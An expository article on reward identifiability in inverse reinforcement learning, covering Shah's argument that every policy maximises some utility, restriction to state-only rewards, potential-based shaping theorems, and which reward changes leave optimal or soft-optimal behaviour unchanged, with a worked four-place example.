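# How far behaviour determines a reward function, and whether restricting rewards to states helps

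## The claim that every behaviour maximises something, and the proposal to restrict goals to states

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and much of economics, control theory and machine learning describes agents as choosing actions to maximise the total. One can also start from the behaviour and ask which reward functions would make it optimal. There are usually many. If a reward function may refer to everything the agent has done so far, then some reward function fits any behaviour at all, and we learn nothing about an agent from being told that it maximises some reward. A common proposal to make the claim more informative is to let the reward depend only on the state the agent is in. How much this helps is largely a mathematical question, and most of the relevant results come from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards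 from observed behaviour.

### A utility function for every policy

The proposal responds to a puzzle about expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each possible outcome a value, works out how probable each outcome is under each available action, and takes the action with the highest average value. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from a research group that studies the prospects of AI, gives the usual argument for choosing this way. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. They will pay a small sum to swap their apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and another to swap the pear for an apple. They end up with the apple they started with and less money. According to the argument, anyone who avoids every loss of this kind must be choosing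 as an expected utility maximiser would. Arguments like this are called coherence arguments.

Some writers on AI safety expected advanced AI systems to be coherent in this sense, and went on from there to expect them to pursue goals. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that nothing about goals follows, because every possible behaviour already maximises some utility function. His construction is short. Take any policy, that is, any rule for choosing actions. Write $h$ for the history so far (the full sequence of states and actions) and $a$ for an action the agent might take next, and set

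$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, which is the most possible, and an agent that departs from it at any point collects less. So the policy maximises $U$, whatever the policy is. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. If the policy chooses at random among several actions, $U$ can give 1 to each action it might take. The policy then still maximises $U$, but so does any policy that chooses among the same actions with different probabilities.

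As AI Impacts notes, the observation had been made before. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) used a closely related one for a different purpose, to show that a reward function for well-behaved AI must exist in principle. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. If $H$ is not empty, every optimal policy for this reward produces behaviour from $H$ with certainty. The paper calls the example trivial and immediately turns to whether a machine could represent such a reward or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

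Both versions work when the agent's activity goes on for ever, but they can differ when it can end. Suppose a policy takes the agent straight into a terminal state, after which there are no more rewards. Under Shah's rewards, the agent might do better by departing from the policy once. It would forfeit a single 1, then collect a 1 at each later step by doing whatever the policy prescribes after the new history. A reward for membership of $H$ prevents this if $H$ contains only the histories that the policy itself could produce, because after one departure the history never belongs to $H$ again.

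*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a critical reply to Shah, restates his argument that, since any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviours are goal-directed, maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts this argument as technically sound but faults it for what it leaves out.

### Goals as functions of states

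The fruit trader prefers apple to pear, pear to quince and quince to apple. No assignment of numbers to the three fruits can match these preferences, so as long as the outcomes are fruits, the trader is not maximising anything. But once outcomes are whole histories, the trader does maximise something, because we can give the highest number to the history in which they go round in a circle and pay at each turn. The coherence argument counted against circular trading only because it assumed that the trader cared about which fruit they ended up with.

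The natural response to the claim that every behaviour maximises something is to require that goals rank only states of the world. The ranking then doesn't depend on how the agent reached a state or which action it is taking.

How much has to go? Shah's function depends on the history and on the action, and dropping the history alone achieves little. If a policy chooses its action by looking only at the current state, then a reward of 1 for the chosen action in each state and 0 for the others does the same work as before. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that any positive number will do in place of the 1. A reward that may depend on the current state and the action taken there is a state-action reward, and it is still permissive enough to fit every such policy exactly. The restriction with a chance of biting is to a state-only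 reward, which depends on the current state and on neither the action nor the next state. (Admitting the next state alongside the current one would let the action back in, through the place it leads to.)

Every behaviour is still optimal for some state-only reward, because a constant reward, which Cao and his co-authors also mention, is a function of the state and makes all actions optimal. A useful test must require more, for instance that the reward make the behaviour better than the alternatives and not merely as good. The restriction to states also excludes nothing if each state is described finely enough to record everything that came before, since a function of states can then be any function of histories.

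Whether the repair adds content therefore divides into two questions:

- Which behaviours does it rule out?
- When a state-only reward does fit, how far does the behaviour pin that reward down?

Whether restricting goals to states excludes any behaviour is a separate question from whether the remaining behaviours determine a goal. If the restriction excluded nothing, saying that an agent has a goal over states would be as empty as saying that it has a goal over histories. But a restriction could exclude many behaviours and still leave each remaining one compatible with very different goals, in which case we could know that an agent had a goal without being able to tell which. Conversely, nearly every behaviour might fit exactly one state-only reward.

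The fruit example is too simple to settle either of them, because it concerns single choices between things one gets immediately. An agent that acts over time may pass through a state it gets nothing from to reach a better one, so its choices do not simply rank the states it can move to next.

### States, actions and discounted reward

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual finite version. This version has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The model also includes a rule for where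 the agent starts, a reward function and a discount factor.

In this setting, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, whereas the policies in Shah's construction could respond to the whole history. Ignoring the earlier history does not lower the maximum achievable reward, as Cao and colleagues remark, because the past affects the future only through the current state.

Much of what follows uses the example of an agent that moves between four places: Home, Office, Café and Library. From Home or Office it can go only to Café or Library, and from Café or Library it can go only to Home or Office, so every history alternates between the two pairs. The agent always arrives at the place it chooses. The places are the states, and each offers two actions, named by their destinations. A state-only reward consists of four numbers, one for each place, and a state-action reward consists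 of eight, one for each permitted move.

The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number below 1 by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. In the example $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The return of a history is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Suppose that the Café carries a reward of 1 and the other places carry 0, and that the agent starts at Home and shuttles between Home and the Café. It collects nothing at first, then 1 after one step, nothing after two, 1 after three, and so on. Its return is $0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \cdots$, or about 4.74. Had it started at the Café and shuttled in the same way, its return would have been about 5.26.

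These two figures are values of the policy at Home and at the Café. The value function of a policy, $V$, gives the expected return from each state for an agent that follows the policy. One can also ask for the expected return if the agent first takes some particular action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on with the policy afterwards. This is the action value, written $Q(s,a)$, and for a state-action reward it splits into what the agent gets now and what it can expect later:

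$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the transition dynamics. For a state-only reward the first term is simply $R(s)$, the same for every action, so all the differences between actions come from the second.

### Exactly optimal and soft-optimal agents

To infer anything from behaviour, one has to assume something about how the agent turns rewards into choices. Two assumptions dominate the literature.

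An exactly optimal agent takes only actions with the highest expected return. If several actions tie, there are several optimal policies, but they all share one value function. Cao and colleagues recall that there is always a deterministic optimal policy, so such an agent will typically take a single action in each state. Watching it therefore shows which action is best, but not by how much. Changing the reward slightly usually leaves the behaviour the same, but once the change makes another action better, the agent switches to it completely.

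A soft-optimal agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The size of the bonus at each step is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the agent's choice, where entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$, is a measure of randomness: it is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and greatest when it takes all actions equally often. Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Cao and colleagues derive the resulting choice rule,

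$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

in which $V$ and $Q$ now include the entropy bonuses still to come. The agent takes better actions more often, but it takes every action sometimes. If there are two actions and one is better by 1, then with $\lambda = 1$ the agent takes the better one about 73% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the figure is above 99.99%, and with $\lambda = 10$ it falls to about 52%. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero the agent approaches exact optimality.

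For anyone trying to work backwards, this agent is much more informative. Taking logarithms for two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b),$$

so the relative frequency of two actions measures the gap between their values, and not just its sign. It also disposes of the constant reward as a universal explanation. An agent with the same reward everywhere has only the entropy bonus to pursue, and will take all available actions equally often. Any other pattern of choice calls for a reward that varies. What the frequencies do not measure directly is the reward itself, because an action value mixes the immediate reward with everything the agent expects afterwards. Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of the subject.

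*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that behaviour attributed to an entropy bonus can also be explained by a dynamic discrete choice model, which economists fit to decisions such as workers' choices between job offers. In these models the agent maximises exactly, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities are the same as those of a soft-optimal agent with $\lambda = 1$, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two agents.

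### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a known reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also identified a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a great many different rewards would make the observed policy optimal. This problem remained even though their first method assumed that rewards depend only on the state. To choose among the candidates, they used heuristics, such as preferring the reward that most clearly distinguishes the observed policy from other policies.

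Even unlimited observations cannot distinguish between two rewards that would lead the agent to behave identically. An observer who watches a soft-optimal agent for long enough, in an environment where it can get from any state to any other, can estimate each action probability by counting how often the agent takes that action in that state, and can estimate the transition probabilities in the same way. Cao and colleagues therefore take the policy and the dynamics as known, along with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and ask what remains uncertain about the reward. Skalse and colleagues also study the limit of infinite data.

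Results of this kind show that behaviour identifies the reward *up to* some family of changes, meaning that it determines the reward except for changes in that family, which cannot be detected from the data. Mathematicians are still extending such results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for very general state and action spaces, that a soft-optimal agent's behaviour identifies its reward only up to two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping, which amounts to giving the agent a bonus for entering each state and taking it back when the agent leaves. The other is any change to the reward for state-action pairs that have probability zero.

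Whether the leftover uncertainty matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues stress that it is often harmless, since someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy for the same environment can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one. Cao and colleagues have a more demanding aim, which is to predict what an agent will do in a changed environment. This requires the reward the agent actually faces, because two rewards that explain its present behaviour equally well may lead to different predictions in the new environment. They trace this aim to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so a pattern fitted to past decisions is a poor guide to decisions after the change.

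## Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping gives an agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. The idea came out of attempts to make agents learn faster. An agent whose only reward lies at a distant goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These rewards are easy to get wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

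Klassen gives a simplified version without discounting. A cyclist moves along a row of positions, losing 1 for every move and gaining 100 on reaching the goal at the end. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back now gain 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the cyclist does better to go back and forth for ever than to finish. If the designer also takes away 3 for every move back, the round trip loses 2, as it did originally, and going back and forth no longer brings a gain. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, report that many recent methods of adding rewards in environments where the task itself seldom gives any can still inadvertently change which policies are optimal.

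### The theorem

The repair in the bicycle example follows a general rule, due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential. Then, whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. The theorem has two halves:

- **Sufficiency.** For every potential $\Phi$, every original reward $R$ and all transition dynamics, the optimal policies for $R + F$ are exactly the optimal policies for $R$.
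- **Necessity.** If an added reward $F$ does not have this form for any $\Phi$, then there are some dynamics and some original reward $R$ for which no policy that is optimal for $R + F$ is optimal for $R$.

The wording of the second half follows the lecture notes *Inverse RL*. In 1975, Evan Porteus published a result similar to the first half, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023).

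The first half of the result holds in every environment, so someone inferring rewards from an optimal agent's behaviour can never rule out shaping. The second half guarantees only that any other addition to the reward changes the optimal behaviour in at least one environment.

### Why the added rewards cancel

To prove sufficiency, follow an agent through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up only the shaping terms, discounting each one as usual. Over the first $N$ steps they come to

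$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the following step subtracts the same amount, so everything cancels except the two ends. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) With finitely many states, $\Phi$ is bounded, and $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks towards zero as the history goes on. Over an infinite history $h$ the shaping terms therefore add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the new return is

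$$G'(h) = G(h) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping changes the return of every history from a given start by the same constant. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return also changes by the same amount, and the best policies remain the best. This argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the result holds for all of them. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, since a policy that fell short of the optimum by 0.1 still falls short by 0.1.

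The same calculation works from any state the agent may reach, which gives

$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the gaps between those values don't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal agent's action values shift in the same way. The gaps determine how often the agent takes each action, so those frequencies don't change.

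In the environment with four places, let $\Phi$ be 10 at the Café and 0 at Home, Office and Library, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Shaping then adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to the reward for entering the Café and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it. The agent always leaves one step after it enters, so the subtracted 10 is 9 when discounted to the moment of entry, and the two changes cancel.

Shaping adds 9 to the agent's reward when it enters the Café and subtracts 10 when it leaves a step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the later loss is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. If the agent could stay at the Café, each further step there would add $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$. An agent that entered and never left would get 9 and then lose 1 at every later step, and those losses also have a discounted total of 9.

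The gain and loss fail to cancel only when the agent starts at the Café. It then loses the 10 without having received the 9, so every history is worth 10 less. Because this loss is the same whatever the agent does, it gives the agent no reason to change its behaviour.

### Why no other addition is always harmless

For the four places there is also a short proof of necessity. Let $F$ be any set of eight bonuses, one for each permitted move, and suppose that the original reward happens to be $-\tfrac12 F$. Adding $F$ turns it into $+\tfrac12 F$. A policy that was optimal before collected as little of $F$ as possible from every state, and a policy that is optimal afterwards collects as much as possible. One policy can do both only if all policies collect the same amount from each state. Call that amount $C(s)$. Then any permitted move from $s$ to $s'$ must satisfy

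$$F(s,s') + \gamma\, C(s') = C(s),$$

because the agent gets the bonus for the move and then, whatever it does next, collects $C(s')$ from there on. Rearranging gives $F(s,s') = C(s) - \gamma\, C(s')$, which is potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -C$. So if $F$ is anything else, the rewards before and after the addition have no optimal policy in common.

Whether a bonus changes behaviour can depend on the original reward. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 for entering the Café and no penalty for leaving. If the original reward for entering was −0.5, the agent always went to the Library instead. With the bonus, it gains 0.5 each time it enters, so it always goes to the Café. But if the original reward was 1 at the Café and 0 elsewhere, the agent already went there whenever it could, and the bonus doesn't change its behaviour. In a single fixed environment, many changes besides shaping may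 also leave behaviour unchanged, as the next section describes.

Shaping might also have been special only because Ng and colleagues considered such a wide range of environments. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), the proof of necessity by Ng and colleagues requires that any state might follow any other under any action, as if one knew nothing about the dynamics. In practice one usually knows something, for instance that an agent on a grid cannot jump from one corner to another, and this knowledge might make further additions safe.

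*Calculus on MDPs* proves that often it does not. The proof considers only environments whose transitions all appear on a given list. The proof also requires that whenever the list allows two different states to follow the same state, the list also allows the agent to reach them by different actions. Potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is then still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies in all these environments, whatever the original reward. The four places meet this condition. Each action there has a single possible destination, so the list fixes the dynamics completely, and still only shaping is safe for every original reward.

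### One utility over histories, many rewards per step

Shaping can make a reward look very different. Suppose again that the original reward is 1 at the Café and 0 elsewhere. We can reshape it with the potential of 10 at the Café, or with a potential equal to each state's value under an optimal policy, which is 5.26 for the Café, 4.74 for Home and Office, and 4.26 for the Library. Klassen notes that with the second choice the new optimal value of every state is zero. The table shows what the agent gets for each kind of move under the three rewards, and the returns of two policies from Home.

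| | Original reward | Φ = 10 at the Café | Φ = optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or Office to Café | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Home or Office to Library | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Café to Home or Office | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Library to Home or Office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return from Home, always choosing the Café | 4.74 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Return from Home, always choosing the Library | 0 | 0 | −4.74 |

The difference between the two policies is 4.74 in every column. For any two histories from Home, the same one is better under all three rewards, and by the same amount. Even so, someone reading the agent's goal off these columns might say that the first agent likes being at the Café, the second likes arriving there and dislikes leaving, and the third has no interest in the Café but hates going to the Library.

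The return is a utility function over whole histories, since it gives each history a number. From a fixed start, shaping adds the same constant to every history's return. In expected utility theory, adding a constant to a utility function changes no preferences, even between gambles. Shaping does change how the rewards divide that utility among the steps. In the first column, the agent receives reward for time spent at the Café, while in the third it receives a penalty as soon as it makes a choice that will cause it to miss a visit.

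The converse also holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the returns of all histories from a state $s$ rise by a constant $k$ if and only if the new reward comes from the old one by shaping with $\Phi(s) = -k$. So shaping covers exactly the ways of redistributing a fixed utility among the steps of a history. In a related result, Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who knew the exact return of every possible history from every possible start, which is much more than behaviour alone could reveal, would still not know the reward for each step. Shaping with any potential that is zero at the starting states would fit the data equally well, and so would any change to rewards for steps that the agent can never reach.

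The ambiguity therefore arises only when we write goals as rewards per step. A utility over histories from Home would describe the agent's goal without dividing it among steps. Shah objected that utilities over histories fit any behaviour. Shaping raises a different problem, which comes with the per-step form that restricting goals to states presupposes. The restriction may also help to solve this problem, since neither shaped reward in the table depends on the current state alone. A later section covers which potentials do yield state-only rewards.

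If the agent can start in several states and the potential differs between them, shaping changes how the returns from those states compare. Before shaping, an agent that shuttled between Home and the Café had a return of 5.26 if it started at the Café and 4.74 if it started at Home. With the potential of 10 at the Café, the returns are −4.74 and 4.74, so the Café is now a much worse place to start than Home. Behaviour doesn't reveal this change, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. To detect it, we would have to ask the agent to compare histories, or gambles over histories, that begin in different states. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons rule out every potential that differs between starting states.

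Comparisons between short pieces of a history could reveal even more. Suppose an agent could report, with the right kind of random error, whether it would prefer a single step into the Café or a single step into the Library, with nothing to follow. According to Skalse and colleagues, enough such reports would determine the reward for every possible step. An agent's choices don't provide this information, because each step it takes leads to further steps.

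### When histories end

After $N$ steps, the telescoping sum leaves a remainder of $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which disappears only if the history continues forever. If the history stops, the remainder depends on the final state, which the agent may be able to influence. In terms of the loan, an agent whose history ended at the Café would never repay the 9.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the second. With shaping and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first yields $0.9 \times 1000 = 900$ and the second only $100 + 0.9 \times 10 = 109$, so the agent wrongly chooses the first. The same happens for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

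Setting $\Phi$ to zero wherever a history ends solves the problem, because the shaping reward on the final move then cancels the potential left over from earlier moves. This applies even if the history ends only because someone stops it after a fixed number of steps. The state the agent is in when stopped then needs a potential of zero, though it can keep its usual potential in histories that pass through it. *Reward Shaping* gets the same result for histories of fixed length by subtracting the final state's potential at the end. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final move, but this doesn't work, because the states just before the end may have different potentials too.

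One can also treat a terminal state as a state that the agent never leaves and where every step has a reward of zero. Shaping would add $\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(s)$ at each of those steps. For $\gamma$ below 1, this is zero only if $\Phi(s)$ is zero, so terminal states must have zero potential for their rewards to stay zero. Skalse and colleagues include this condition in their definition of shaping.

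### Dependence on the discount factor

The discount factor appears in the formula for $F$, so two rewards that are equivalent for one agent may not be for an agent with a different discount factor. An agent whose only rewards are the 9 for entering the Café and the penalty of 10 for leaving is indifferent between the Café and the Library if it discounts by 0.9. A less patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.5$, values a visit at $9 - 0.5 \times 10 = 4$ and goes to the Café whenever it can. A more patient one, with $\gamma = 0.99$, values a visit at $9 - 9.9 = -0.9$ and stays away. An observer therefore needs to know or assume the agent's discount factor to work out which differences in reward do not affect its behaviour.

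Adding the same amount to every reward is a special case of shaping when $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of −10 in every state adds $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ to each step. Without discounting, a potential that is the same everywhere adds nothing, as *Calculus on MDPs* notes. Undiscounted returns may also not converge to a finite total, so Klassen requires that, under every policy, the agent eventually reaches a state that it cannot leave and that gives no further reward. He also requires that state's potential to be zero.

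### Learning with a shaped reward

Designers use shaping because it can change how an agent learns without changing which policy is optimal. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) recommends a potential close to the optimal value function and warns that a badly chosen one can slow learning. The third column of the table shows the ideal case, in which an agent can act optimally by looking only at the reward for its next move.

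Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping affects Q-learning in the same way as a change to the agent's initial value estimates. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose one agent receives shaping rewards, and another receives none but starts with estimates that are higher than the first agent's by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in each state $s$. If the two have the same experiences, they make identical corrections to their estimates at every step.

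Suppose the first learner begins with estimates of zero and moves from Home to the Café. It receives the bonus of 9, and its estimates at the Café are zero, so its estimate for the move was too low by 9. The second learner receives no bonus, but its estimate for each action at the Café is 10, worth 9 after discounting, so its estimate for the move was also too low by 9. Wiewiora's proof continues by induction. If the corrections have matched so far, the two sets of estimates differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$ in each state, so the next correction matches as well.

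The difference of $\Phi(s)$ is the same for all actions in a state, so it has no effect on a learner that chooses actions by comparing its estimates. Wiewiora says almost all the rules in use work this way, including the softmax rule, which takes better-looking actions more often. The equivalence also explains why shaping can be risky. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find it even once. If the initial estimates are too high and the dynamics are deterministic, the time is only polynomial. Many current methods revise the added rewards while the agent learns, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the relation between the speed of revision and the stability of learning as unresolved.

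An observer who doesn't know the agent's initial value estimates can't detect shaping, even by watching the agent learn. A Q-learner that heads for the Café early on may receive a bonus for entering it, or it may receive no bonus but have started with a high estimate of the Café's value. After the same experiences, the two learners choose every action with the same probability.

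## Other changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

Shaping leaves behaviour the same in every environment. An observer usually has data from only one environment, where other changes to the reward may also go undetected. Which changes go undetected depends on whether the observer watches an exactly optimal agent, watches a soft-optimal one, or asks someone to compare whole histories.

### Sorting rewards into classes

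Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that maps a reward to everything an observer could learn from unlimited data about an agent with that reward. If the observer watches behaviour, $f(R)$ is the agent's policy under the reward $R$. Rewards with the same $f(R)$ form a class, and an observer can't tell them apart with any amount of data from this source.

The purpose for which someone wants the reward also sorts rewards into classes. Let $g$ be the function that turns a reward into the result they need, say an optimal policy. Learning the wrong reward does no harm if $g$ gives the same result for it as for the right one. So the data source is good enough for this purpose if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

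$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In other words, each class of $f$ must lie inside a class of $g$.

An observer who knows $\lambda$ and how often a soft-optimal agent makes each move between the four places can work out what an exactly optimal agent with the same reward would do, because every change to the reward that preserves those frequencies also preserves the best actions. But the observer can't work out the soft-optimal agent's frequencies from the exactly optimal agent's actions. An exactly optimal agent goes to the Café whether the Café is worth 1 or 2, but a soft-optimal agent goes there more often if it is worth 2.

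If two rewards give the same action values, anything computed from those values is also the same for both, so further calculation cannot distinguish them. A method that estimates action values as an intermediate step therefore loses any difference between rewards that doesn't affect those values.

### Five changes

A transition is a single step, made up of a state, an action and the next state. Besides shaping, these are the main changes that can go undetected:

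- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the Café gives 1 and the other places 0, the Café could give 2 instead.
- A constant shift adds the same number to every reward. The Café could give 2 and the other places 1.
- Redistribution across next states changes how the reward for an action depends on where the action leads, but keeps the expected reward. If an agent that sets out for the Café ends up at the Library half the time, rewards of 1 for reaching the Café and 0 for ending up at the Library could become 0 and 1.
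- Rewards for unreachable transitions, which the agent can never make from any of its starting states, can take arbitrary values. No move leads straight from Home to the Office, so a reward of a million for that move would make no difference.
- An optimality-preserving change is any change that keeps the set of optimal actions in every state. The Café could give 1 and the Library −50.

Adding a constant to every reward is a case of shaping when histories never end, but when they can end, adding 1 to the reward at every step before the end gives the agent a reason to delay it.

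Redistribution can change the goal a reward describes without changing behaviour. In the example, the original reward is for reaching the Café, while the redistributed reward is for setting out for the Café and ending up at the Library. The agent chooses only whether to set out, and both rewards make setting out worth 0.5, so its choices are the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and Cao and colleagues did not need to consider this ambiguity because their rewards could not depend on the next state. State-action and state-only rewards cannot be redistributed in this way.

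The optimality-preserving changes form by far the largest family. Skalse and colleagues describe them with a function $\Psi$ of states. A new reward $R'$ has the same optimal actions as the old one if and only if some $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Since at least one action in each state reaches equality, $\Psi(s)$ is the highest value of the left-hand side that any action achieves. Only one function has this property, namely the optimal value function for $R'$. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions for $R'$.

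From this definition, we can construct such a reward by choosing any $\Psi$, then rewarding each optimal action so that its value equals $\Psi(s)$ and every other action so that its value is lower. With $\Psi = 0$, optimal actions get 0 and the rest get penalties of any size. For an agent that likes the Café, the penalty for going to the Library could be 1 from Home and 1000 from the Office. Other choices of $\Psi$ add shaping to such penalties.

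### What each source determines

The table gives four of the results that Skalse and colleagues prove for rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

| Data source | Changes that the data cannot detect | Is the scale known? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal policy that takes every optimal action sometimes | All optimality-preserving changes | No |
| Soft-optimal policy, with $\lambda$ known | Shaping; redistribution across next states | Yes |
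| Noisy comparisons of whole histories, with the noise level known | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; any values on unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Preferences over lotteries of whole histories | As for noisy comparisons, and also positive scaling | No |

The condition in the first row is needed because a constant reward would again fit any policy if the agent might have left out some optimal actions. The agent must also break ties in a way that depends only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise, as Skalse and colleagues remark, it could encode its whole reward function in the decimal digits of the probability that it picks one of two equally good actions.

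The first two rows assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. Someone who only watches the agent learns nothing about states it never visits. If the agent is soft-optimal, the only additional rewards that can change without the observer noticing are those for unreachable transitions, because the agent tries every action and eventually visits every state it can reach. If the agent is exactly optimal, rewards in some reachable states can change unnoticed too. For example, an agent that starts at Home and likes the Café never visits the Library, though it could. The reward for leaving the Library could be a million, as long as the penalty for entering it is large enough to keep the agent away.

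Most of these sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, because shaping, scaling and redistribution all preserve the optimal actions, and rewards for transitions that never happen don't matter. Redistribution in particular can do great harm in a different environment, as a later section explains.

### How noise reveals scale

Doubling every reward doubles the return of every policy, so the best policy remains the best and an exactly optimal agent behaves as before.

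A soft-optimal agent weighs its rewards against an entropy bonus, whose weight $\lambda$ is in the same units as the rewards. Suppose the Café gives 1, the other places give 0, and $\lambda = 1$. For an agent at Home, the values of going to the Café and going to the Library differ by 0.9, because the Café's reward comes one step later and is discounted. The agent therefore goes to the Café 71% of the time. If the Café gives 2, the gap is 1.8 and the agent goes there 86% of the time. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can calculate the gap from the percentage, and so learn the scale of the reward. The observer needs to know $\lambda$ because doubling it along with the reward would leave the percentage at 71%.

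Noisy comparisons reveal scale in the same way. Suppose that someone repeatedly compares the same two histories, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and makes more mistakes the closer their returns are. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{prefers } h_1)}{P(\text{prefers } h_2)} = \beta\,\bigl(G(h_1) - G(h_2)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. With $\beta$ known, an observer can compare every history with one fixed history and recover all the returns, except for a constant that they share.

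Someone who never makes a mistake reveals less, because their answers show only which history is better, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, error-free comparisons, even between short pieces of histories, do not determine which policy is optimal. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives 3 or 0 with equal chances, and the history then ends. The second action is better, because its average reward is 1.5. Replacing 3 with 1.5 leaves every comparison the same but lowers that average to 0.75, so the first action becomes better. A person who makes mistakes at known rates would reveal that the gap between 1 and 3 is twice the gap between 0 and 1.

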